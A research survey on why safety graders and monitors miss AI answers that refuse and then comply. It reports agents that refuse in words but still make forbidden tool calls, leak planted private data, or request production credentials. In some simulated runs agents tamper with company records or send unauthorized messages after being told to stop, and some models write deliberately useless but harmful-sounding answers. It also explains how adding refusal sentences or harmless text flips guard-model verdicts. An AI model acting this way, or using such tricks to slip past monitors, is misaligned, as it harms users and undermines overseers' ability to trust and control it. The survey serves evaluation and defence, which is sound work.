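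With the neutral prompt, agents attempted a forbidden call and then revealed the planted data in 11 to 57 percent of runs, depending on the model. This was more common than the GAP cases, in which agents refused in words but attempted the call anyway. Someone who read only the text would notice the revealed data but miss the GAP cases.

### Which came first

The benchmark's scoring checks for a refusal only in the final message, which comes after all the tool calls, so every refusal it counts came after the forbidden call. The scoring therefore can't show that an agent refused in words while acting, which is what the benchmark's name suggests. Some of these agents may also have declined earlier, but many may have declined only after acting, which would make theirs late refusals.

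Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that an agent may make an exploratory call, see sensitive records and decide not to pass them on. They consider this less likely when the agent made only one forbidden call. But an agent that looked at the records and stopped would also be expected to make one call and then refuse. Their stronger argument is that the query itself is the violation, whatever the agent does with the result.

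The same rule would ignore a refusal that came before the agent complied. If the agent declined in an early message but then called the tools and handed over the data at the end, its final message would contain no refusal, so the run would count as a data leak.

Software blocked the forbidden calls in a third of the runs, which further complicates the results. An agent that can't get the records may end by writing that it can't provide them, which could match a refusal phrase even though the agent never chose to decline. The software also removed personal data from the tools' output, making it easier for a final message to pass as safe. Cartagena and Teixeira separately classified the unsafe runs without blocking and found 511 GAP cases. The rates in the table imply about 1,000 GAP cases in total, so roughly half seem to come from the blocked runs. The counts of 219 and 211 also include blocked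 runs.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) provides better evidence that models can refuse and act at the same time. It tested seven open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, that had a tool for reading web pages. Each of the 296 harmful requests came with the address of a relevant page. When a model called the tool, it also wrote a genuine refusal in the same turn 33.6 percent of the time. The share ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 46.6 percent for Mistral-Nemo. Because the refusal came in the same turn as the call, it was probably not a reaction to the page's contents.

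These calls could do little damage by themselves, because the tool only read stored pages. *Mind the GAP* describes a more troubling contradiction in some GPT-5.2 runs, where the agent's text replaced private details with a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" while its tool calls contained the real values. Cartagena and Teixeira don't count these runs separately. A late switch to refusing can't easily explain them, since the text hid the same details that the tool calls contained.

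They propose that text and tool calls pass through partly separate decision processes, and that safety training has mainly shaped the process for text. Their own results show that the separation is far from complete, since safety instructions also influence tool calls. The safety-focused prompt raised the share of GPT-5.2 runs without a forbidden call from 31 to 73 percent and helped all the other models too.

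### Naming the danger and calling the tool

Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the fewest forbidden calls, but when it did attempt one, it had usually named the danger in its reasoning. Cartagena and Teixeira found this in 222 (87 percent) of Claude's 254 unsafe runs without blocking. In one run with blocking, Claude identified an attempt at manipulation in its reasoning and resolved not to help bypass security. It then concluded that the tools had their own access controls, which could determine what the user was allowed to see. Claude requested four sets of production credentials, and the software blocked the requests.

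An agent that relies on access controls may not be reckless, since in many workplaces a server checks each request and returns an error if the employee lacks permission. The simulated tools had no such checks and returned all their data whatever the agent asked for. But their descriptions said the data was sensitive, and an agent can't know that someone else has set up the controls correctly. Still, the test measures what agents attempt in a simulation, and a real system might block some of those attempts or change how the agent behaves.

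The figure of 87 percent is also uncertain. A program sorted the runs by keywords, and nobody measured how often it agreed with human readers. It classified 629 of 636 unsafe runs in the law office as cases where the agent named a risk and then acted. Words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" are common in legal work, so they can trigger the keywords even when the agent isn't considering any danger. Claude's example shows that this kind of failure happens, but the program's count is only a rough guide to how common it is.

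A model can also name a danger without refusing, as when it reasons that a warning will make an answer safe. In its reasoning in the example, Claude rejected the role the user had given it but never rejected the task. Its later tool calls conflicted with what it had said about security, but it had never clearly refused to look up the credentials.

### Agents that seem safe because they do little

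With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a safety rate of 80 percent, mostly because it called no tools in 74 percent of the harmful runs and so couldn't make a forbidden call. When it did call tools, it avoided forbidden calls less than a quarter of the time. All six models were between 11 and 24 percent on this measure, and Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead in safety comes mainly from avoiding tools.

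That conclusion may be unfair to Claude. The right response to a harmful request is often to make no tool call, so looking only at runs with calls leaves out the runs in which the agent behaved best. The remaining runs will look unsafe for any model. A fairer test is whether the agent still uses its tools when the request is harmless.

DeepSeek V3.2 shows why this check matters. When the prompt encouraged it to use tools, its share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21 to 50 percent, the opposite of what happened with the other five models. The rise came mainly from runs with no tool call at all, which went from 7 to 35 percent. The model remained poor at distinguishing permitted calls from forbidden ones. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why encouragement made it less active.

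Nawal and colleagues compared harmful and harmless requests, and graded the answers as well as the tool calls. When the user only wanted a summary, six of their seven models read the page in at least 99 percent of cases, and Mistral-7B did so in 95 percent. Given harmful requests, Mistral-7B called the tool only 7.8 percent of the time. Even if it was refusing to use the tool, it often wrote a harmful answer from what it already knew, so 67.2 percent of its responses were harmful overall.

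### Does a refusal in chat carry over to tool calls?

A model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out as an agent. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions: one for ordinary chat, one for a model with tools, and one that also put the tool-using model under pressure. They used rules covering 20 forbidden actions to decide whether a tool call was unsafe.

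The main measure was the share of harmful requests that a model refused in chat but answered with an unsafe call when it had tools. A mismatch shows that a refusal in chat doesn't guarantee a refusal with tools. It isn't a mid-generation reversal, because the chat and tool versions ran separately.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call without a chat refusal |
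|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

*Results with tools and no added pressure. The last column follows from the study's other figures.*

Pressure raised the mismatch to 66 percent for Qwen and 35 percent for Mistral, but had no such effect on the other three models. The last column shows that every model was less likely to make an unsafe call for a request it had refused in chat. The rate halved for Llama but fell by only about a sixth for Qwen.

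The wording may also have contributed to the mismatch, because the versions with tools often named a specific tool to use and so differed from the chat versions in wording as well as in the tools available. Command R's low rate also reflects inactivity. The model called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Gupta and colleagues then measured the refusal signal along a refusal direction at the point where the model chooses what to write. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. To test whether the weaker signal caused the unsafe calls, they raised it to its level for the matching chat request and had the model respond again.

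| Model | Unsafe calls that disappeared | Because the model made no call | Because it made a safe call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 87% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 29% | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 15% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 9% | 3% |

Restoring the signal mostly stopped the models from acting. When they still called a tool, 80 to 96 percent of the calls were unsafe. Pushing further in the same direction also made the models less useful. In Mistral and Llama, pushing hard enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87 to 90 percent of the calls for harmless requests.

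Gemma's 90 percent is weaker evidence because only 13 percent of its 300 test prompts had originally led to unsafe calls. In Gemma and Qwen, removing the direction also made chat refusals more common, when removing a refusal direction should make them less common, so the signal may mix refusal with other things that affect whether a model acts. The results are consistent with a weakened refusal signal causing part of the problem, but most unsafe calls in four of the models have some further cause.

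Nawal and colleagues got similarly mixed results when they pushed their models' activations along a refusal direction taken from ordinary text. Harmful calls fell by 71 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo and rose by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B. They also ran a test closer to what developers do, training each model on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary helpful answers, with no tool calls.

Training a model to refuse in text can teach it not to act. In three of the seven models, such training reduced harmful tool calls by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models still called the tool for at least 95 percent of harmless requests. Of the other four, two stopped calling tools even for harmless requests, one repeated fragments of tool calls, and one became noticeably less willing to use the tool for harmless summaries. Each model was trained only once, so it isn't clear whether the models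 or the training recipe caused these differences.

All the models in these two experiments on internal activity were open-weight, and most were small. Gupta and colleagues recorded a single proposed call without running it, so their agents never saw a result that might have made them stop. The experiments are better evidence of how refusal can fail to transfer than of how often it does in current commercial agents.

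### Refusals that hold and refusals that give way

A grader should count an agent's refusal only if no later step advances the task. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) applies this rule when deciding whether a web agent has halted. A refusal that meets this condition is a *sustained refusal*, and it becomes a *reverted refusal* if the agent later advances the task.

The rule doesn't cover what the agent did before refusing. The final refusals in *Mind the GAP* would count as sustained because the run ends there, even though the agent had already made a forbidden call. A full record therefore needs to include the harmful steps before the refusal and any steps after it.

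In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, an agent did reverse a refusal. GPT-5.4 at first refused to help in the same scenario of the founder and his investors. It then accepted the founder's claim that the issue was resolved, rewrote the plan for closing the company and drafted a board consent that would approve the payment after the fact. Because the founder had spoken in between, this is closer to a user talking an agent out of its refusal than to an agent reversing itself unprompted.

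In another run, GPT-5.5 changed course without settling on a refusal. After sending the investors the misleading notice, it found stronger evidence of fraud and passed information from the founder's laptop to the lawyer. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but while he was away it warned the investors not to rely on the notice. The warning may have reduced the harm, but the agent had no permission to send it. Lynch and colleagues argue that the agent should have refused to help further. If we measured only whether the agent stopped helping with the fraud, this run would count as a success.

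Gemini 3 Flash came close to refusing. Its reasoning described the request as a red flag and mentioned a possible cover-up, but the model sent the notices anyway. It never decided to decline, so this is another case of recognising a danger without refusing.

These cases involve newer models than the other agent tests, but they can't show how common such reversals are. The researchers searched for striking failures, adjusted the scenarios to find them, and had an AI model play the people involved. They counted how often each model tampered with company records, which GPT-5.5 did in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 1 of 20, but not how many of those runs also contained a refusal, or whether the refusal came before or after the tampering.

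## Why graders miss answers that change course

Most graders assign a single label to a whole answer or run. When a model declines and then helps anyway, the label depends on which of the two parts the grader detects.

### Searching for refusing words

The simplest graders search an answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared a phrase search with GPT-4 and the paper's own guard model, WildGuard, on answers that are hard to classify. The phrase search had an F1 score of 71.0 out of 100, compared with 92.8 for WildGuard and 98.1 for GPT-4. F1 penalizes both missed refusals and false alarms.

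Phrase searches make mistakes in both directions. In *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster. It replied that it was sorry to hear about the hamster, and the search counted this as a refusal. In the same study, human readers found that a Mistral model fully refused 87.5 percent of 200 unsafe prompts, but the search found refusals in only 67 percent.

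A better list of phrases would reduce these errors, but a phrase search still can't show whether the model went on to help. The 50-token check that Zhang and colleagues used has the same limit.

### Cutting answers short

Testers often limit the length of answers to save time. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) let two small models write 100 tokens and a larger one 150, because models often open with a short disclaimer before giving harmful content. The earlier method they built on stopped at 64 tokens.

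In the invented eight-sentence answer about a dangerous procedure, the model refuses for about 60 tokens before it states the first step. A grader shown only the first 64 tokens would see the refusal and a few words of the next sentence. If it were shown 100, it would see two dangerous steps but not the recovery that follows.

### One label for a mixed answer

Many graders classify an answer as either refusing or helping, but not both. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), two language models graded the answers of 21 open-weight models to four sets of prompts. Each grader had to give each answer exactly one label: refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. An answer that declines and then gives harmful instructions fits the definitions of both refusal and unsafe compliance, and the grading instructions didn't specify which label took priority.

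The two graders agreed almost perfectly on how often each model refused harmless prompts (correlation 0.990), but much less on how often each complied with harmful ones (0.356). On one set of prompts, one grader put the harmful compliance rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 0.11 percent, and the other put it at 1.12 percent. The disagreements clustered in answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a cautious opening, where reversals are also most likely. Many models' harmful compliance rates were close to zero, so a few borderline answers could change them a lot.

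One of the researchers read 50 disagreements and judged one grader right in 47 cases and the other right in 41, so both must have been judged right in at least 38. This is possible only if the researcher treated refusal and safe compliance as equivalent, so most of these cases were probably not disagreements about harm. The check provides little evidence about which grader handles mixed answers better.

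Some guard models label only whether an answer is harmful, not whether it is a refusal. Rao and colleagues counted these models' harmful verdicts as compliance and their safe verdicts as refusals, so no answer could be graded as a mix of the two.

### One refusal flag for a whole run

An agent's run contains many messages, and graders differ in which ones they read. Cartagena and Teixeira looked for a refusal only in the final message. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to check every message, because agents sometimes refuse after several tool calls. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) explains that AgentHarm counts the whole run as refused if any message is a refusal. *SafeArena* (2025), a test of web agents, also gives each run a single refusal flag based on the full trajectory.

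AgentHarm's rule detects late refusals but doesn't account for the order of events. It would count all three invented runs about tricking someone into revealing private information as refusals, even though the agents took anywhere from none to all of the harmful steps.

AgentHarm's separate harm score can reveal part of the difference. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the task the agent completed, mostly through fixed checks such as whether a payment tool received the right card number. An agent that refuses and then finishes the task would get both a refusal flag and a high harm score. However, to find out whether manipulated agents can still do the work, Andriushchenko and colleagues also computed the score for only the runs without a refusal. This second score suits a test of ability, but it excludes every run in which an agent refused and then complied.

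### What separate rates leave open

Suppose a study reports that agents refused in a share r of runs and did harm in a share h. Let o be the share of runs with both. The share with at least one of the two is r + h − o, which can't exceed 1, so o must be at least r + h − 1. It also can't be larger than either rate:

$$\max(0,\; r+h-1)\;\le\; o\;\le\;\min(r,\,h)$$

With a refusal rate of 50 percent and a harm rate of 40 percent, anywhere from 0 to 40 percent of runs could be both refusals and harmful. The table shows the two extremes for 100 runs.

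| | Refusal only | Harm only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest overlap | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Largest overlap | 10 | 0 | 40 | 50 |

In the first row, every refusal was effective. In the second, four out of five refusals came in runs where the agent also did harm. A reader who has only the two rates can't tell these agents apart.

Cartagena and Teixeira make this argument for counting the overlap directly, but their example is wrong. They write that with a refusal rate of 60 percent and a harm rate of 80 percent, the overlap could be near zero. The rates add to 140 percent, so at least 40 percent of runs must contain both.

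Real results can leave the question just as open. On AgentHarm's harmful tasks, Yildirim found that DeepSeek 3.2 refused in 47.7 percent of runs and had an average harm score of 38.9 percent. The average includes partial credit, so it isn't a share of runs, but the same limits apply. Runs with a refusal could have contributed anywhere from none of the score to all 38.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average harm score of 5.5 percent, so its runs with a refusal can't have contributed more than 5.5 points, whatever its refusal rate.

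Low rates therefore limit how common reversals can be, but moderate rates barely do. Researchers who have the individual runs can find out how common reversals are by counting the runs with both labels, though that count doesn't show whether the refusal or the harm came first.

### How guard models learn to trust a refusal

A guard model that reads the whole answer can still miss a reversal if its training data contained hardly any. *When Refusal Looks Safe* examined the training sets of two guard models, WildGuard and GuardReasoner. The table gives the full counts for answers to harmful prompts.

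| Labels in the training data | WildGuard's data | GuardReasoner's data |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Complies, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refuses, harmful | 0 | 114 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuard's data have the label "unharmful". During training, a model can therefore do well by treating a refusal as proof that the answer is safe.

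How the training data was made helps explain the gap. Rao and colleagues instructed language models either to refuse or to comply with each prompt, then used GPT-4 to re-sort answers that didn't match the instruction. This produces many answers that clearly refuse or clearly comply, but few that do both. When the researchers noticed that an early version of their classifier mislabelled helpful answers containing warnings, they had GPT-4 write more of them. But most of the new examples answered harmless prompts, so the classifier could learn little from them about harmful help that follows a refusal.

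To test whether guard models had learned the shortcut, *When Refusal Looks Safe* added one ordinary refusal sentence to each harmful answer and left the rest unchanged. There were three such sentences, and three control sentences, including one about the capital of France. A *flip* occurs when the guard model labels the original answer harmful and the altered one unharmful. With I = 1 if sentence p flips answer i, and I = 0 otherwise, the flip rate over N harmful answers is

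$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\max_{p}\; I_{i,p}$$

An answer counts once if any of the three sentences flips it. On a test set with 282 harmful answers, refusal sentences at the start flipped WildGuard's verdict on 37.7 percent of them, compared with 0.7 percent for control sentences. WildGuard had originally labeled only 67.4 percent of the harmful answers as harmful, and only those could flip. Refusal sentences flipped 56 percent of them.

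The effect grew as the refusal became more complete. A bare apology flipped the guard model's verdict on 7.1 percent of the answers, an apology with an unfinished refusal on 16.0 percent, and a full sentence on 37.7 percent. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they supplied longer refusals to base models, but in their test the refusal changed what the model wrote next, while here the harmful text stayed the same.

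| Guard model | Control at start | Refusal at start | Refusal in middle | Refusal at end | Refusal at start, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.7% | 37.7% | 18.9% | 19.6% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 5.0% | 21.7% | 9.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 5.7% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 4.6% | 18.1% | 8.5% | 23.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.3% | 6.4% | 2.8% | 10.6% | 0.4% |
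| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 5.0% | 8.9% | 4.3% | 16.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3.9% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

*Flip rates on the test set with 282 harmful answers.*

A refusal at the start of an answer imitates a model that refuses and then complies, while one at the end imitates a model that gives all the harmful help and then declines. The refusal at the end flipped more verdicts than the one at the start in both Llama Guard models and in the smaller Qwen3Guard. On a second test set, WildGuard's flip rates were between 54.8 and 59.4 percent at all three positions.

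Smaller guard models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones of the same family, by 6 to 7.5 percentage points on average. In the larger Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models, adding a refusal at the start of an answer flipped the verdict only about 2 percentage points more often than adding a control sentence did, so most of their flips at that position may come from adding any sentence, whatever it says.

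Two other guard models, whose developers used a data set called Aegis2, had flip rates of 5.6 and 4.9 percent, close to their control rates. Aegis2 includes 5,200 additional safe answers that explain harms, suggest alternatives or redirect the conversation, so refusing words are less closely tied to safety in that data. This supports the explanation, but the guard models also differ in other ways. Training the same model with and without harmful answers that contain refusals would be a more direct test.

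Five of the guard models also give a separate refusal label, but it is a poor backup. When a refusal sentence flipped the harm label, the refusal label also changed in 61.6 percent of cases for WildGuard and 18.6 percent for the larger Qwen3Guard. The answer looks like an ordinary refusal if both labels change, and like harmless help if only the harm label does. Either way, the harm goes unrecorded, and a developer who uses the same guard model as a live filter might let the answer through.

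### Removing the shortcut

The repair in *When Refusal Looks Safe* switches off small parts of the guard model without retraining it. A search assigns each attention head and neuron either to a set M that stays or to a set 1 − M that goes. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}}(M) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{shortcut}}(1-M)\;+\;10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}}$$

The first term is low when the remaining parts give the right labels. The second is low when the removed parts reproduce the mistaken labels, and the third keeps the removed set small. The search used at most 450 examples per guard model and removed between 0.7 and 8.6 percent of the parts.

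Across the seven guard models in the table, the average flip rate at the start fell from 16.4 to 3.4 percent. The search had used only refusals at the start, but the rate also fell from 7.7 to 2.3 percent in the middle and from 12.2 to 2.8 percent at the end. The guard models recognised genuine refusals about as well as before. The average share of unaltered harmful answers they caught rose from 71.6 to 76.7 percent.

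That still leaves nearly a quarter of harmful answers undetected. The repair was also much less effective for GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a label. All these tests inserted a single sentence into the answers. A model that reverses itself might write several sentences of refusal and a smoother transition, which could affect a guard model more or less.

### Harmless text around harmful text

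Harmless text other than refusal sentences can also hide harm from a grader. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four graders on 100 answers that people had already labelled, half of them harmful. In one test, a language model retold each answer as a story, and a human annotator confirmed that this hadn't changed which answers were harmful. In another, the researchers placed complete harmless answers before and after the original.

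| Grader | Original answers | Retold as a story | Harmless answers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| HarmBench's grader | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |

*Share of the 50 harmful answers that each grader labelled safe.*

WildGuard was the most accurate of the four graders on the original answers, but when harmless text was added before and after each answer, it labelled all 100 safe. This change had little effect on HarmBench's grader, but a long enough harmless passage after the answer raised its miss rate from 12 to 94 percent. Turning the answers into bulleted lists slightly improved every grader's accuracy.

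When an answer starts with a refusal and ends with safety advice, the harmful help in between is also surrounded by harmless text, though usually much less of it. The results therefore suggest that graders may miss harmful help in long mixed answers, but they don't show how many reversals graders miss. There were also only 50 harmful answers, so each one changes the rate by 2 percentage points.

Length alone can cause graders to miss harmful content. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Overflip* that five of nine small classifiers changed at least one verdict from malicious to benign as the text grew longer, even though the malicious content remained. They tested prompts, so it is unclear how often this happens with long answers.

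### Labels that allow for mixed answers

Röttger and colleagues labeled each answer as full compliance, full refusal or *partial refusal*, which covers any combination of the first two. Partial refusal explicitly includes answers that refuse and then do what the user asked. Two annotators read each answer and agreed in 93.8 to 98.4 percent of cases, depending on the model.

Another solution is to grade an answer as compliance if it gives harmful help, even if it also contains refusing words. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) did this for Sorry-Bench in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, following the benchmark's own criterion that partial fulfilment counts as compliance even with disclaimers. This prevents an opening apology from making a harmful answer count as safe. However, the label doesn't show the reversal, because an answer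 that refuses and then helps gets the same label as one that helps throughout.

The same study graded agents with AgentHarm's rule, which counts a whole run as a refusal if the model refuses at any point. A model that declined and then helped would count as complying on Sorry-Bench but refusing on AgentHarm, so refusal rates from the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

### How common mixed answers are

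No good count exists of how often graders miss these answers from current models. The closest is from Röttger and colleagues, who labelled the answers of 2023 models by hand and then had GPT-4 classify them using the same three labels.

| Model | Safe prompts, by hand | Safe prompts, GPT-4 as grader | Unsafe prompts, by hand | Unsafe prompts, GPT-4 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 21.6% | 5.6% | 0.5% | 0% |
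| Llama 2, no system prompt | 15.6% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.2% | 0.4% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

*Share of answers labelled as partial refusals, for 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts.*

On unsafe prompts, human graders found 53 mixed answers in 1,000, while GPT-4 used the "mixed" label only five times. Giving a grader this label evidently doesn't ensure that it will use it. Newer graders may do better, but researchers need to check this before relying on the graders' counts.

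Even hand counts of partial refusals don't measure how often models refuse and then comply, because the refusal and the help can come in either order and the label doesn't record whether the help was harmful. Many of the mixed answers to safe prompts were just clumsy. For example, when a user asked about killing time at an airport, Llama 2 declined to promote harmful activities, then suggested ways to pass the time.

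The 114 harmful refusals in GuardReasoner's training data also don't show how often models write such answers in ordinary use, because the dataset's builders selected and filtered the material.

### Answers that only sound harmful

Graders can also record harm where there is none. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle errors that make them useless. None of the tested monitors that read only the answer could distinguish these responses from real help, but probes on the models' internal activity detected them reliably.

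An attack success rate counts an answer as harmful even if its instructions are deliberately useless. If a model refused and then gave such instructions, it would appear to have switched to complying, even though it was still withholding real help. More capable models were better at writing these useless answers, so the error may become more common. To avoid it, graders would have to check whether the instructions are correct, which takes expert knowledge that a general grader may lack.

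### Labelling each segment

None of these graders records the order of refusals and harmful help within an answer. The following scheme does. It combines the practices above, but no one has tested it as a whole.

1. Keep the complete record, including reasoning and tool calls where available. Note whether a length limit or an outside filter ended it.
2. Divide it into segments: sentences in a chat answer, or messages and tool calls in an agent's run.
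3. Ask two separate questions about each segment, with the whole record in view. Does it refuse the task? Does it give harmful help or carry out a harmful step?
4. Record where each change occurs, and how much harm comes before and after each refusal.
5. Have people check a random sample, including answers that look like plain refusals.

Nawal and colleagues provide a precedent for the two questions. They had GPT-4o decide whether the written part of each agent turn was a refusal, and separately score the harm in the response from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The segment scheme adds order. Let R_i = 1 if segment i refuses and H_i = 1 if it is harmful. Then

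$$\text{refuse-then-comply: } R_i = 1,\; H_j = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{recovery: } H_i = 1,\; R_j = 1$$

for some segment j that comes after segment i. A single record can meet both conditions. A model that stops partway without any refusing words has also recovered, so the record should show whether it finished the task.

The more segments a grader labels, the more likely it is to make at least one mistake. If it wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless segments as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, about 8 percent of plain refusals with eight segments would contain at least one false alarm. With forty segments, about 33 percent would. This is the main reason for checking by hand. Checking also helps estimate how many reversals the grader misses. If people read 300 apparent refusals and find no harmful help, the true rate is probably below about 1 percent.

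The invented agent run below shows how the scheme works.

| Segment | What the agent does | Refuses | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declines the task in a message | Yes | No |
| 2 | Looks up harmless background with a tool | No | No |
| 3 | Takes the first harmful step with a tool | No | Yes |
| 4 | Takes the second harmful step | No | Yes |
| 5 | Declines to continue in a message | Yes | No |
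| 6 | Takes the third harmful step | No | Yes |
| 7 | Gives the user the harmful result in its final message | No | Yes |

Three common graders and the segment scheme would record this run as follows.

| Grader | Result |
|---|---|
| Phrase search in the first message | Refused |
| Refusal in any message | Refused |
| Refusal in the final message | Complied |
| Segment labels | Changes to complying at segment 3, to refusing at 5 and to complying again at 6; two harmful segments before the second refusal and two after it |

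The final-message check correctly marks the agent as having complied, but it would give the same result for an agent that had never refused. AgentHarm's harm score would show how much of the task the agent completed, but not that half of the harmful segments came after its second refusal.

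## Monitors that watch an answer as it is written

A live monitor scores an answer while the model is still writing it, so that software can stop the answer partway. A grader labels the answer only after it is finished, when the user may already have read it. The live monitor has to work from the text written so far and score it as fast as the model writes. Even a monitor that correctly flags a harmful answer can fail if the user receives most of the harmful text before the flag.

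Monitoring is harder when an answer switches from refusing to complying partway through. The invented eight-sentence answer about a dangerous procedure reads as an ordinary refusal for about its first 60 tokens, so a good monitor must not flag it before then but must flag it quickly afterwards.

### Detection delay

Let o be the position of the first harmful token and α the position of the first alarm. The *detection delay* is α − o, measured in tokens, and is negative if the alarm comes first. At roughly twenty tokens a sentence, a delay of 7 tokens would let through about a third of the first dangerous step in the example, and a delay of 40 would let through both steps.

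Ordinary accuracy scores don't measure how early a monitor raises an alarm. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied answers in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. A rule that only checked whether an answer had reached the length limit identified these answers almost perfectly, but it could never raise an alarm before the end. Probes with nearly equal accuracy scores also gave very different amounts of warning. Repetition may build up more gradually than harmful help does, so the paper's warning times are less likely to apply to harmful answers than its findings about accuracy scores.

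Software can hide a short delay in detection by holding text back. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, tested a system that holds 40 tokens in a buffer. When the monitor detects harm, the system rolls the text back and has the model try again, up to five times. With a small Qwen model, the share of answers that a grader judged safe rose from 47.5 to 85.7 percent without written reasoning, and from 43.8 to 72.0 percent with it. The retries made users wait an average of 70 extra tokens without reasoning and 101 with it. A repaired answer may look like an uninterrupted refusal, although the model first wrote something else.

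### Why repeated checks add up

A live monitor may check an answer hundreds of times. In the usual scoring rule, which *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes, a single alarm at any point marks the whole answer as unsafe. If each check of a harmless answer has a probability p of a false alarm, and the n checks are independent, the false-alarm rate per answer is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the false-alarm rate p is 0.1 percent per check, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 4.9 percent over 50 checks and about 26 percent over 300 checks, one at each token. To keep that chance at 1 percent over 300 checks, the monitor could make only about one false alarm in every 30,000 checks.

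Real checks aren't independent, because each one covers nearly the same text as the one before. A harmless answer about poisons may look suspicious from beginning to end, while a recipe never does. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per check, the rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.1 percent, if the same answers triggered false alarms at all 50 checks, to 5 percent, if no answer triggered more than one. Assuming the checks are independent gives a rate close to that worst case.

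The remedy is to count false alarms per answer. De Negri and colleagues run the monitor over complete harmless answers and choose the lowest alarm threshold that keeps the share of answers that trigger any alarm within a fixed limit. They keep that threshold for the test.

Many monitors also require more than one suspicious token before raising an alarm. Qwen3Guard's streaming version requires two tokens in a row that look harmful. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless tokens, and these errors were independent, a given pair would cause a false alarm one time in a million. In practice, errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the actual reduction in false alarms is smaller.

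*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that monitors relying on the single highest token score often react to isolated keywords in harmless text. Requiring evidence from several segments improved the share of harmful cases detected at a 1 percent false-alarm rate by 35.55 percent. However, waiting for more evidence delays detection, and a short burst of harmful help between two refusals might not contain enough evidence to trigger the monitor.

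### Classifiers that read the stream

Training a streaming classifier is awkward because most data sets label only the finished answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had language models write harmful and harmless examples from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. They then used labels for whole answers to train a language model to predict, at every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful. During training, they gradually replaced each token's score with the highest score up to that point in the answer, because a stream that has stopped can't resume.

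Together with a second classifier for prompts, this classifier blocked over 95 percent of attempts to get forbidden chemical-weapons information, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. The pair raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. An earlier prototype had refused about 44 percent of traffic. Tests of that prototype also exposed a programming error outside the classifier that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, about six sentences, after the alarm. Delay in the serving software can therefore matter more than delay in the classifier.

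In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label each sentence in 29,000 answers, then used software to mark the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful words. Their monitor stops an answer once it has counted k harmful tokens. Raising k increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84 to 98 percent, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99 to 91 percent.

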